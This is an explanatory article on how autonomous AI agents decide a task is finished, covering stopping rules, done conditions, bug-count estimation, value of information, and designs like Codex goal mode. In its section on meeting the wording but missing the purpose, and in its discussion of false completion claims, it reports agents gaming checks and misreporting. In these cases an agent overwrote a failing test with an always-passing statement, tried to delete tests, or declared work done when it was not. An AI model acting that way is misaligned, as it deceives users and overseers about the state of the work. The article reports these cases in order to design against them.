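# How Autonomous Agents Should Decide a Task Is Finished and Stop Acting

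## What it means for an agent to stop

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text, and they repair software, answer customers or carry out research without a person approving each step. At every step, the agent must decide whether to continue or stop, which is a separate question from how well it does the work. An agent that stops too early leaves the task unfinished, and someone may assume it is finished. One that stops too late wastes time and money, and sometimes spoils work that was already correct.

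The question of when to stop is older than AI. Mathematicians and economists study it as optimal stopping, and a standard example is a house seller who must decide whether to take today's offer or pay for another day of advertising. Language-model agents complicate the question because the same system often does the work, reports on it and decides when it ends.

### The loop, and one run through it

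*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the basic cycle of the company's coding agent, Codex. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and can end the run. The harness sends the model a text containing the instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and the model generates a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as running a command or editing a file, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. That output is the observation on which the model bases its next action. The cycle repeats until a reply contains only a message for the user.

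Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file of login code. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In the second, it reads the login code and the tests. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. In the fourth, it calls no tools and replies that it has fixed the bug and the tests pass, and the loop ends.

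The loop ended there because the fourth reply contained no tool call. It would have ended the same way if the tests had still been failing, or if the reply had been a question to the user, which Bolin points out it sometimes is. He also notes that a coding agent's main product is often the changed code on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

This design is common. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) uses the documentation of 17 widely used agent frameworks (ready-made kits for building a harness) to examine how each decides whether to continue or stop. In 13, the decision depends on something the model generates: an agreed phrase, a call to a special finishing tool, or the absence of tool calls. In three, the framework's own code computes the decision from recorded state or a counter. The documentation for the remaining framework doesn't make clear which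 method it uses. Wang, Wang and Wu chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate for agents in general.

### How runs end

The agent is not the only party that can end a run. The main endings are these:

- The agent declares success, in a closing message or through a finishing tool.
- The agent gives up. It reports that it cannot do the task, or it declines to.
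- The agent hands the task over to a person or a stronger system, which is called escalation. In the test environment that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built for coding agents, one tool ends the run and files a ticket describing the obstacle, what the agent has tried and what help it needs.
- The harness cuts the run off. Anthropic gives separate labels to runs that hit a limit on turns, spending or retries, and to runs that broke on an error.
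- A person stops it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes standing routines, such as an hourly sweep of a feedback channel for bug reports, where each task ends on reaching its goal but the routine itself runs until somebody turns it off.

The status recorded when an agent stops can be wrong. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has one status for a completed task and another for an agent that is stuck or unable to proceed. Wang and colleagues read its source code and found that a reply with text and no tool call marks the task as completed. An agent that sends such a reply halfway through a repair therefore gets the same status as one that finished it.

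### Finished, believed, said, stopped

People easily confuse four things: the task is finished, the agent believes it is finished, the agent says it is finished, and the agent stops acting. In the login repair, all four happened within two turns, but each can happen without the others.

Whether a task is finished depends on the state of the code. In the third turn, the agent made the edit before the second test run, so if the edit was right, the fault was gone before any test confirmed it or any message claimed it. Agents can keep working long after the code is correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of many repair runs and later ran tests that the agents never saw on each version. In their core experiments, with two models and two sets of tasks, the median successful run took 35 to 60% of its steps after the first correct version. One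 of the models, Qwen3-Coder, typically had a correct repair by step 30 on the Python tasks and stopped at step 48.

Belief is harder to define for a language model, so here it means only the agent's estimate of how likely the task is to be finished, as far as its output reveals one. Suppose the three login tests never try an expired password, and the login still accepts expired passwords. After the third turn, the agent may write in its working notes that the fault is gone and then go on to tidy the comments. It holds a false belief, but it has neither told the user anything nor stopped. More generally, agents often continue an activity despite holding a belief that should end it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a source that kept returning nothing useful. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called the results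 useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most of them rarely stopped because of that judgement.

An agent can also say "fixed" in a progress message while the fault remains and it has more tool calls to make. If the record or the code shows that the work isn't finished, this is a false completion claim, which researchers now measure as a separate error. Agents can also label a finished task as unfinished. Wang and colleagues had agents in simulated telecom support label their replies with the stage the task had reached. After they removed a formatting wrapper from the replies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model's labels were correct at every mid-task checkpoint. Once the task was complete, its labels were correct only 48% of the time, and every wrong label named an earlier stage.

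An agent can stop acting without finishing its task or claiming to have finished it. A two-turn limit on the login repair would have ended the run before the edit, leaving the fault in place. Agents also stop early without a limit forcing them to. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research run that lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent sketched a hypothesis, announced that it had completed the first stage and was ready for the next instruction, and stopped. It had written no experiment code, and it scored zero. What it reported was accurate, but it should have kept working.

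If a harness ends the loop whenever an agent replies with only text, an agent that pauses to comment also stops. Wang and colleagues tried such a rule in simulated runs, and 45.5% of the runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it needed to act.

### Degrees of belief and what they are worth

An agent repairing a fault has to judge from test results, error messages and its own reading of the code whether the repair is correct. The usual way to express such a judgement is a probability, a number from 0 to 1 that stands for a degree of belief. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the number should move when new evidence comes in. For a test that passes,

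$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})\,P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

where the bar means "given that".

Suppose an agent attempts 100 repairs and its first edit is correct in 60 of them. Its test passes 95% of correct repairs, but also 30% of wrong ones because it misses some faults. Then 57 correct repairs and 12 wrong ones pass. Since 57 of the 69 passing repairs are correct, a pass should raise the agent's belief that a repair is correct from 60% to about 83%. A failure should lower it to about 10%, since only 3 of the 31 failing repairs are correct. If the test always gives the same result on the same code, running it again should not change the belief.

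An agent deciding whether to stop needs to consider the stakes as well as the probabilities. Expected value combines them by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a correct repair is worth $100, and a wrong one that the user takes for correct costs $50 to find and undo. Submitting before the test has an expected value of 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $50 = $40. After a pass, the expected value of submitting rises to about $74. After a failure, submitting has an expected loss of about $35, so the agent should do something else. The agent should also weigh any gain from continuing against each step's model fees, waiting time and risk of breaking code that works.

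### Two errors, and why they trade off

A premature stop ends a run while the expected benefits of further work still outweigh its drawbacks, and a runaway run continues when they no longer do. Both definitions depend on the evidence available at the time, so a sensible decision to stop can still turn out badly.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which presents a method for finding failures in the records of agents' runs, uses different definitions. It calls a stop premature if the required end conditions do not yet hold, and counts a "termination miss" when the agent goes on reasoning or calling tools after its final answer. These definitions are easier to apply to a log, but they give wrong results on tasks the agent cannot finish. Chen and colleagues study repairs in which, for example, the agent lacks permission to change the source folder and only someone with higher privileges can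 grant it. Once the agent has established this, asking for help is the right choice, even though it leaves the task unfinished. An agent that keeps retrying the edit is in a runaway run, although it has never given a final answer. Chen and colleagues call this over-persistence, and they call the opposite error premature handoff, as when an agent escalates over a passing glitch that one retry would have cleared.

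Some of the steps an agent takes after a correct repair are useful. The agents that Cim and colleagues studied could not see the final tests, so they had to check their repairs in other ways, and checking took up 48 to 63% of their later steps. But in 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct repair, depending on the model and the tasks, the agent went on to break it and ended with a wrong one.

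When the evidence is fixed, lowering one error tends to raise the other. The same 100 invented repairs show why, if another attempt at a wrong repair is worth its cost and further work on a correct one is not:

| Rule | Wrong repairs submitted (premature stops) | Correct repairs worked on further (runaway runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Submit every first edit | 40 | 0 |
| Submit only if the test passes | 12 | 3 |
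| Never submit on this evidence | 0 | 60 |

Moving down the table reduces premature stops but increases runaway runs, and no other way of using this test beats the middle rule on both counts. Better evidence can reduce both. A test that passed only 5% of wrong repairs, and still passed 95% of correct ones, would lower the figures in the middle row to 2 and 3.

Preventing an agent from declaring a task finished does not ensure that the task gets finished. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a strict gate that lets an agent declare completion only if recorded evidence supports every claim in its answer. On synthetic tasks with planted faults, the gate let through none of 288 unsafe completions, while the comparison checker let through 252. But in a follow-up study, recovery succeeded in only 18 of 66 runs, and 17 of those 18 ended with a completion supported by evidence.

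### Stopping rules

A stopping rule takes what the agent has observed so far and returns "stop" or "continue", for example "Submit once the probability of a correct repair reaches 80%, and give up after 40 steps". "Stop at the first correct repair" does not qualify as a stopping rule because the agent cannot observe correctness directly. Cim and colleagues use this instruction as an oracle, an ideal that no real agent can follow, to calculate how many steps perfect timing would save.

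Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt. This doesn't rule out a stopping rule for repairs, because the rule doesn't need to predict whether arbitrary processes will halt. The harness can count steps and end the run at the fortieth, and a checker that cannot tell whether a repair is correct can return "unknown". The count does have to cover the agent's whole loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found published agent projects where no effective limit covered the loop, so paid calls to models and tools could repeat indefinitely.

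## Stating what counts as finished

A done condition is a statement about the world or the work that must be true for a task to count as finished. A stopping rule tests whether it is true. For example, "the login refuses expired passwords" is a done condition, and "stop once two separate tests show that it does" is a stopping rule based on it.

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends that a request state by default what counts as finished, under the label "Done when", along with the goal, the relevant files and any constraints. Its examples include tests passing and a bug no longer reproducing. This works when a test can show that the task is finished, but an agent looking for every bug can't test whether any remain. An agent improving a draft can always make another change, and one monitoring a server has no endpoint. In each case, the agent has to ask a different question before it stops and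 track a different quantity.

| Kind of task, and the stopping question | What the agent must track | Badly stated | Well stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable condition: does it hold now? | Which requirements a check has confirmed on the current version | "Fix the login." | "The three existing login tests pass unedited, and a new test shows that the login refuses an expired password." |
| Coverage: how much is still missing? | The share of a known list covered, or an estimate of what remains unfound | "Find bugs in the login code." | "The log shows that you have read all 40 files, and at most 4 of the latest 200 crashes come from faults that occurred only once." |
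| Best effort: would another round improve the result enough? | The quality of the best version so far, and the gain from recent rounds | "Make the help page as clear as possible." | "Score each draft on these five criteria. Stop after eight rounds, or when two in a row add less than a point, and submit the best draft." |
| Standing duty: is this incident over, and should the watch continue? | The latest reading, the time since the last check, and the date the duty ends | "Keep the login server healthy." | "Check the error rate every five minutes until 31 March. Open an incident above 2%, and close it after 30 minutes below 2%." |

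### Targets, drafts and standing duties

A good target can make an open-ended task testable. One example goal in OpenAI's *Prompting* is to get a home page's "time to interactive", the delay before a visitor can use it, below one second. Speeding up a page has no natural end, so the one-second limit sets one. The agent still has to record which version of the code each check ran on, because any later edit can break a requirement that an earlier check confirmed.

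Some qualities have no such figure. For web design, Anthropic replaced the question of whether a page is beautiful with four criteria: coherence, originality, technical execution and usability. One agent produced designs and another scored them over 5 to 15 rounds. The scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer running the trials regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so an agent working this way should keep its best version as well as its latest.

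A standing duty, such as keeping a server healthy, has no overall done condition. An agent that treats "the server is healthy" as a goal could reasonably stop after the first good reading. It is better to give each incident its own done condition and give the duty an end date or a person who can cancel it. OpenAI's products also separate goals from standing duties. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* covers goals and "thread automations" in separate chapters, and *Follow a goal*, the company's guide to the goal feature, recommends goals "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog".

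### Estimating what a search has missed

Coverage is easy to track when there is a list. An agent that has to read 40 files can count them, although the count should come from a log rather than the agent's own account. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read everything. Engineers at the security firm built a tool that records which lines the agent has read.

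The agent can't count undiscovered bugs, so it has to estimate how many there are. One way to do this is capture-recapture, which ecologists devised for counting animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying the method to software inspections by two reviewers.

Suppose review A finds 20 bugs and review B finds 15, with 12 in common. B found 12 of A's 20 bugs, or 60%. If A's bugs are a fair sample of all the bugs, B found about 60% of the total. B's 15 bugs are then 60% of the total, which makes 25:

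$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of bugs each review found, $m$ is the number both found, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total. Together the reviews found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different bugs, so about 2 are left.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the overlap had been 10, the formula would have given 30 bugs, with 25 found and 5 left. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment and Defect Data* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors.

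The formula also assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that B is equally likely to find a bug whether or not A finds it. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers divide the files between them, because they will find few bugs in common, and too low if they share blind spots. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous for an agent deciding whether to stop. Suppose the code has 100 bugs, and a certain model can notice only 25 of them. Two runs of that model, catching 80% and 60% of those 25, would find 20 and 15 bugs, with 12 in common. The formula would again estimate 25 bugs in total, leaving 2 to find, when 77 actually remain.

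Real agents come close to this. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 code repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had agents search the old versions. Over ten runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found an average of 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs per run, yet on average 57% of one run's findings also turned up in another. Applying capture-recapture to two of those runs would suggest that each had found more than half of all the bugs. False alarms explain little of this gap, since a panel of four models, including Luna, judged about 85% of the agents' findings to be real. The researchers graded a sample without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with it on 93% of the findings that both could decide.

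A second review by a different model is of limited help, because models tend to catch and miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues compared other models with nine Luna runs on bugs that maintainers had fixed. The other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had caught, but only 5% of those that all nine had missed. Random picks within each type of bug would have found 12 to 17% of either group. A second review that uses a different method is probably a better choice. The bugs that maintainers fixed were more likely to appear only in a particular environment or when a person looked at the output. An agent reading code will tend to miss such bugs, but one that operates the program as a user would has a better chance of finding them.

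A capture-recapture estimate from two similar reviewers is therefore best treated as a rough minimum. An estimate of 20 remaining bugs gives the agent a good reason to continue, but an estimate of 2 is only a weak reason to stop if both reviews came from one model.

#### The chance that the next find is new

Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next find will be of a new kind, and it doesn't require an estimate of the total. The chance is roughly the share of finds whose kind has been seen exactly once. Suppose an agent feeds random inputs to the login service and causes 200 crashes, which it traces to 31 different faults. If 6 of those faults occurred only once, the chance that the next crash reveals a new fault is about 6/200, or 3%, so the agent should expect to need about 33 more crashes to find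 one.

This works because the next crash comes from the same source as the first 200. If you pick one of those 200 at random, the chance that its fault appears in none of the other 199 is exactly 6 in 200, so the chance that the next crash has a new fault should be about the same.

The method needs a series of finds in which the same bug can appear repeatedly. Applying it directly to reviews A and B above would be misleading, because each review lists a bug at most once. Of their 35 entries, 11 are bugs that only one review found, so the method would give a 31% chance (11/35) that the next find is a new bug. But if only 2 of 25 equally noticeable bugs remained, the chance would be 8%.

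*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate's mean squared error is at most 5/(*n* − 2) after *n* finds, however common or rare the different kinds are. The typical error is therefore at most 16 percentage points for 200 crashes and about 5 for 2,000. These are worst cases, but they are a reason not to read much into an estimate of 3% from 200 crashes.

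Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using their estimate of this probability to decide when to release software. They describe the estimate as a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true probability 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of samples, so a team that needs a firm guarantee should add a margin.

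The estimate's meaning also depends on who or what makes the discoveries. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) uses it to judge how close a campaign of fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs, is to completion. In fuzzing, the estimate gives the chance that the next input exposes something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that reports from ordinary users would give the chance that a user meets an unknown bug, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

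Many bugs can remain even when the chance of finding a new one is low. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes the number of bugs that exist from the number people will encounter in a given period. For example, a thousand bugs that each cause one in 100,000 crashes would together cause only 1% of crashes.

An AI reviewer told to "find every bug" may never be able to finish. Paina and colleagues found that the results of repeated runs fit a statistical model with a stable core of common findings and an unlimited number of rare ones. An agent's failure to report more bugs is also weak evidence that none remain. When they gave Luna one session per repository, it reported 65 bugs across 20 repositories. When they split the files among 740 separate passes and supplied more context, it reported 2,774.

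A coverage condition should therefore specify how the agent searches and what rate of new finds is low enough to stop, or ask for less than full coverage. Trail of Bits counts "find bugs in [X]" among the worst goals its engineers saw because the agent couldn't tell when it was done and kept reporting bugs of no practical importance. A better goal asked for exactly one unreported critical vulnerability that a remote attacker could exploit in the normal configuration, with proof, and told the agent to stop after finding it. This goal is testable if such a vulnerability exists. Otherwise, the agent needs a separate limit, particularly since Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and writes goals that instruct the agent to persist.

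### Codex goal mode

OpenAI has built a done condition into the loop of its coding agent. The programmer Willison (2026) reported the feature's arrival on 30 April 2026 in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. The user types a goal, and its text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. OpenAI advises users in its guide to name one objective and one stopping condition, say what must not change, and specify the commands or files that will prove progress.

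In the ordinary Codex loop, a reply without a tool call ends the run, but in goal mode it ends only the turn. According to 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code, the harness records the objective, its status, the number of tokens (small units of text that models process) used, the time spent and an optional token budget. If the goal is still active and the user has sent nothing new, the harness starts another turn and inserts a hidden message that repeats the objective and gives the remaining budget.

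The message also contains instructions for a completion audit. The agent must treat completion as unproven, work out concrete requirements from the objective, and check them against the current state of the work. OpenAI specifies that the audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". It also forbids the agent from redefining success around an easier task.

A goal can end in several ways, and the harness records them separately:

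- The agent marks the goal complete after the audit.
- The agent marks it blocked, which it may do only after the same obstacle has persisted for at least three consecutive turns.
- The harness marks it "budget limited" when the tokens run out. It then tells the agent to start no substantial new work, and to summarise its progress, what remains and the next step.
- The harness marks it "usage limited" when the user's account reaches a wider limit.

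The agent cannot set the budget status, and running out of tokens does not make a task complete. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), written a few days after the release, lists the main endings under slightly different names, as achieved, unmet and budget-limited. A person or program can tell from the label whether to use the work, remove an obstacle or consider paying for more tokens.

The agent audits its own work, which is a weakness. OpenAI says Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", so if it is confident but wrong, the run still ends as a success. The agent can also forget the condition in a long session. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complains that Codex stopped prioritizing the original criterion and accepted tests that used stand-ins for the real services, while the same task failed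 in real use. This is one forum complaint and doesn't show how common the problem is, but storing the objective and repeating it every turn is a sensible precaution.

### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents building large web applications over many sessions, each of which began with no memory of the last. Late in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

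They therefore had the first agent expand the user's request into a file of features before any coding began. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the file had more than 200 entries. The entry for the "New Chat" button lists five steps, from opening the main page to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. Every entry starts with the field "passes" set to false, so a later agent can see which features remain and doesn't have to judge whether the application is finished from its general appearance.

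In goal mode, the agent works out the requirements from the user's stored objective each time it audits the work. With a feature list, an agent works them out once, at the start, and writes them down, which makes the remaining work countable and easy to pass between sessions. But if the first agent leaves out a requirement, later agents can complete every entry without noticing. An agent that works out the requirements again at each audit might catch the omission, though it may also interpret the objective differently from one turn to the next. The two designs are easy to combine. One of OpenAI's example goals tells Codex to implement a plan file and create tests for each milestone.

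In later work, Anthropic had two agents agree on what would count as finished for each chunk of an application. The agent that would write the code proposed what to build and how to verify it, and the agent that would judge the code reviewed the proposal until they agreed. For one chunk, a game's level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed these agreements but kept the planning agent that wrote the overall specification. Without the planning agent, the coding agent attempted too little. This suggests that better models need less help dividing up the work but still benefit from a full specification.

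### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

A precise condition can lead an agent to satisfy its wording but not its purpose. In *Respect the Spec*, the programmer ezyang describes how Claude Sonnet couldn't fix a failing test, so it replaced the test's contents with a statement that always passes. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a developer recounts how an agent tried to delete the tests so that none could fail. Either change would have met the condition "no test fails" while leaving the user worse off.

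It makes more sense to keep the outcome precise, limit how the agent may reach it, and specify the evidence it must produce. A vaguer condition would not have solved the problem, because an agent told only to "fix the login" still has to decide what counts as fixed, and the user has less to check its answer against.

The developer whose tests were at risk added a line to the agent's standing instructions saying that losing test coverage is worse than a failing test. The problem never recurred, but this is one person's experience, with no comparison to show that the added line was the reason. Engineers at Trail of Bits take a more systematic approach. They ask Codex to list the shortcuts a model could take to satisfy a draft goal, then rewrite the goal to rule them out. They still find new shortcuts and have to revise the goal again. No list of constraints will anticipate everything, and an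 agent can also satisfy the wording of a constraint while defeating its purpose. For example, it could keep the number of tests constant by replacing useful tests with empty ones.

Requiring evidence can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid. In the *Codex Manual*, OpenAI describes a settings page that displays "Saved" without saving. The request lists the five steps that reproduce the fault, forbids changes to the interface that other programs rely on, and tells the agent to reproduce the fault before proposing a repair. The agent should repeat those steps afterwards.

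For the login repair, the user could ask for the result of the expired-password test on both the old code and the new. A real test should fail on the old code and pass on the new, while a statement that always passes would pass on both. The user could also run the three original tests from a copy that the agent cannot edit. The agent might still pass these checks by writing code that rejects only the one expired account in the test. The user could catch that by trying other expired accounts the agent never saw.

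## Deciding whether one more step is worth its cost

An agent with a clear done condition may still be unsure whether the condition holds. It can usually become more certain by running another test, reading another file or thinking for longer. Each of these takes time or other resources, so the agent has to compare what the next step would use with what it would gain. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to make this comparison for gathering information, and computer scientists later extended the method to thinking.

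### What a test is worth

Suppose an agent has repaired a fault and believes the repair has a 0.7 probability of being correct. Submitting a correct repair earns $100, and submitting a wrong one loses $150. The agent can also hand the task to a person, which earns nothing. Submitting has an expected value of 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $150 = $25, so it is better than handing the task over. With these stakes, submitting is better whenever the agent's probability is above 0.6.

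The agent could first run a test that costs $4 and passes 95% of correct repairs and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the probability of each combination of repair and test result, and how much submitting contributes to the expected value in each row.

| Result | Repair correct | Repair wrong | Contribution if the agent submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes | 66.5% | 6% | 0.665 × $100 − 0.06 × $150 = $57.50 |
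| Test fails | 3.5% | 24% | 0.035 × $100 − 0.24 × $150 = −$32.50 |

An agent that submits regardless of the test result gets the sum of the two rows, the original $25. An agent that submits after a pass and hands over after a failure gets $57.50. The test therefore adds $32.50, the expected loss the agent avoids by not submitting repairs that fail the test. The agent should run the test because it is still $28.50 better off after paying for it.

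The $32.50 is the test's value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves when the agent can learn something before choosing. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) credits Ronald Howard's 1966 work with the first mathematical treatment of the value of information.

A year later I. J. Good, the statistician behind Good-Turing estimation, proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The proof, as Skyrms sets it out in *The Value of Knowledge*, depends on the order of two operations. Without the test, the agent has to add up the rows and then pick one action for both. With the test, it picks the best action for each row and then adds up. The second method can't do worse, because the agent is free to pick the same action in every row. In symbols,

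$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

where $g(k,j)$ is what result $k$ contributes if the agent responds with action $j$. The two sides are equal if one action is best for every result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, gives the same condition: free evidence brings a strict gain unless it makes no difference to what the agent would choose. (Good had predecessors. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.)

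Good's theorem has assumptions that an agent can easily violate. One is that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and checks it by lighting it. A test of a payment system that charges real customers has the same problem. The theorem also assumes that the agent will update its beliefs correctly and then act on them. An agent that would submit its repair even after a failed test gains nothing from running the test.

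### From information to thinking

An agent can improve its decision without observing anything new, for example by tracing through code it has already read and noticing a mistake. The value of computation is the expected gain from a further computation like this, minus its cost. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to two 1968 papers, one by J. E. Matheson and one by Good, who wanted to use it to control a chess program's search.

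*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) gives the example of a computer in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether to treat a patient for a suspected condition. The longer it computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition, but the patient is struggling to breathe in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that shrinks as time passes. The product rises to a peak and then falls, and the computer should act at the peak, even though more computing would make the estimate more precise. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the factor shrinks faster, and a rougher method that gives a useful answer sooner becomes the better choice.

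Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, gives a recent general statement of the value of computation. Written in terms of gains, where Tuisov uses losses, it is

$$\text{VOC}(c \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(h')\big] - U(h) - \text{cost}(c)$$

The terms are as follows:

- $h$ is the history, meaning everything the agent has observed or worked out so far.
- $c$ is the step it is considering, such as a test or a further minute of reasoning.
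- $U(h)$ is the expected value of the best final choice if the agent stops now. In the repair example, this is $25 at the start.
- $h'$ is the history after the step. The agent doesn't know in advance what the step will show, so $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- $V(h')$ is the expected value of doing as well as possible from then on. It includes the option of taking more steps, and it subtracts their costs.
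- $\text{cost}(c)$ is the price of the step in the same units as the value of the outcome.

The agent should stop when no available step has a positive VOC. Otherwise, it should take the step with the highest VOC.

The difficult term is $V$, because it depends on every later decision. The usual definition is recursive:

$$V(h) = \max\Big\{U(h),\ \max_c\big(\mathbb{E}[V(h')] - \text{cost}(c)\big)\Big\}$$

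If there is a last possible step, the agent can solve this by working backwards from it. A common shortcut is to replace $V(h')$ with $U(h')$, which means valuing each step as if the agent had to make its final choice immediately afterwards. The calculation for the first test used this shortcut.

The agent should subtract a step's cost from its value rather than divide the value by the cost. Suppose it has time for only one check before a deadline. A ten-cent check that adds $1 returns ten times its cost, while the $4 test returns about eight times. But the test leaves the agent $28.50 better off, and the ten-cent check only 90 cents. Tuisov notes that ranking steps by value per unit of cost is a heuristic that needs extra assumptions.

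Tuisov also restricts the formula to steps that affect the outcome only through the final decision and their own cost. Running tests on a separate copy of the code qualifies, but editing the code doesn't, because an edit can break something that worked.

### Treating computations as actions

Hay and colleagues turn the choice between thinking and stopping into a decision problem of its own, called a metalevel decision process. "Metalevel" means that the choices are about how to decide, while the "object-level" choice is what to do in the world. The process has four parts:

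- The state is the list of results so far, which is empty at the start.
- The available actions are all the computations the agent could still run, plus one more, which is to stop.
- Running a computation adds its result to the list. The results already on the list determine how likely each new result is.
- Each computation costs a fixed amount. Stopping earns the expected value of whichever object-level action then looks best.

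For the repair, the state is the number of passes and failures so far. The metalevel actions are to test and to stop, and an agent that stops will submit if its belief is above 0.6 and hand over otherwise. The agent therefore treats stopping as an action and compares it with the alternatives at every step. Hay and colleagues contrast this with bandit algorithms, a popular family of methods for choosing what to try next, which have no option to stop because their designers had endless sequences of trials in mind.

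They also prove a limit on how much computing is worthwhile. The limit uses the value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would gain by learning the whole truth at once. An agent that knew whether its repair was correct would submit in 70% of cases and hand over in the rest, for an expected $70, which is $45 more than it gets by submitting now. The average number of tests under the best policy can't exceed this $45 gain divided by the $4 cost of a test, or about 11.

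This limits what the agent spends on average, but not what it spends on any single run. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent can run trials of the second option before choosing. A success followed by a failure returns its beliefs to where they started, so if a trial was worth running before, it is worth running again. When trials are cheap enough, the best policy is to continue while the numbers of successes and failures are equal or differ by one. Most runs end quickly, but a few last very long, and the agent can spend more on deciding than the decision was worth. Each step was still sensible when the agent took it, because the money already spent was gone either way. A designer who needs a firm limit on spending therefore has to add a separate one.

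Some problems do have a firm limit on the number of trials worth running. Suppose the second option's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the first option's rate is known. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy then never runs more than $1/(4c) - 3$ trials, where $c$ is the cost of a trial as a fraction of the value of a success. At a cost of 1%, that is 22 trials. Each new result moves the agent's estimate less than the one before, so eventually no result could move it enough to justify the cost of another trial.

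### Two tests, but not three

The agent with the repair has now run its first test, and the test passed. Its belief rises to 0.665/0.725, or about 0.917, and submitting is now worth about $79.30. It can run a second test that costs the same and is equally accurate. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, with no shared blind spots. (A later section covers tests that do share them.)

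| Passes so far | Belief | Submit now | Test once more, then decide | Gain from the test | Gain minus the $4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | $25.00 | $57.50 | $32.50 | $28.50 |
| 1 | 0.917 | $79.30 | $84.70 | $5.30 | $1.30 |
| 2 | 0.981 | $95.30 | $95.30 | $0 | −$4.00 |

The second test is only just worth running. The whole $5.30 comes from the chance that it fails, which would lower the agent's belief to about 0.41 and lead it to hand over instead of submitting.

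If the second test also passes, the agent's belief rises to about 0.981. A failure on a third test would lower it only to about 0.77, which is still above 0.6, so the agent would submit whether the third test passed or failed. It should therefore submit without running that test.

Running several more tests isn't worthwhile either. The remaining chance that the repair is wrong is about 1.9%, and a wrong repair costs $150, so knowing for certain whether it is right would be worth only about $2.80. This value of perfect information is the most that any series of tests could be worth, and it is less than the $4 cost of a single test.

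Either result of the third test would change the agent's belief, but the test has no value because the agent would make the same choice regardless. Before taking a step, an agent can therefore consider what it would do after each possible result. If the answer is always the same, it should skip the step. The agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues kept querying a source after calling its results useless, so by their own assessment the further queries had no value.

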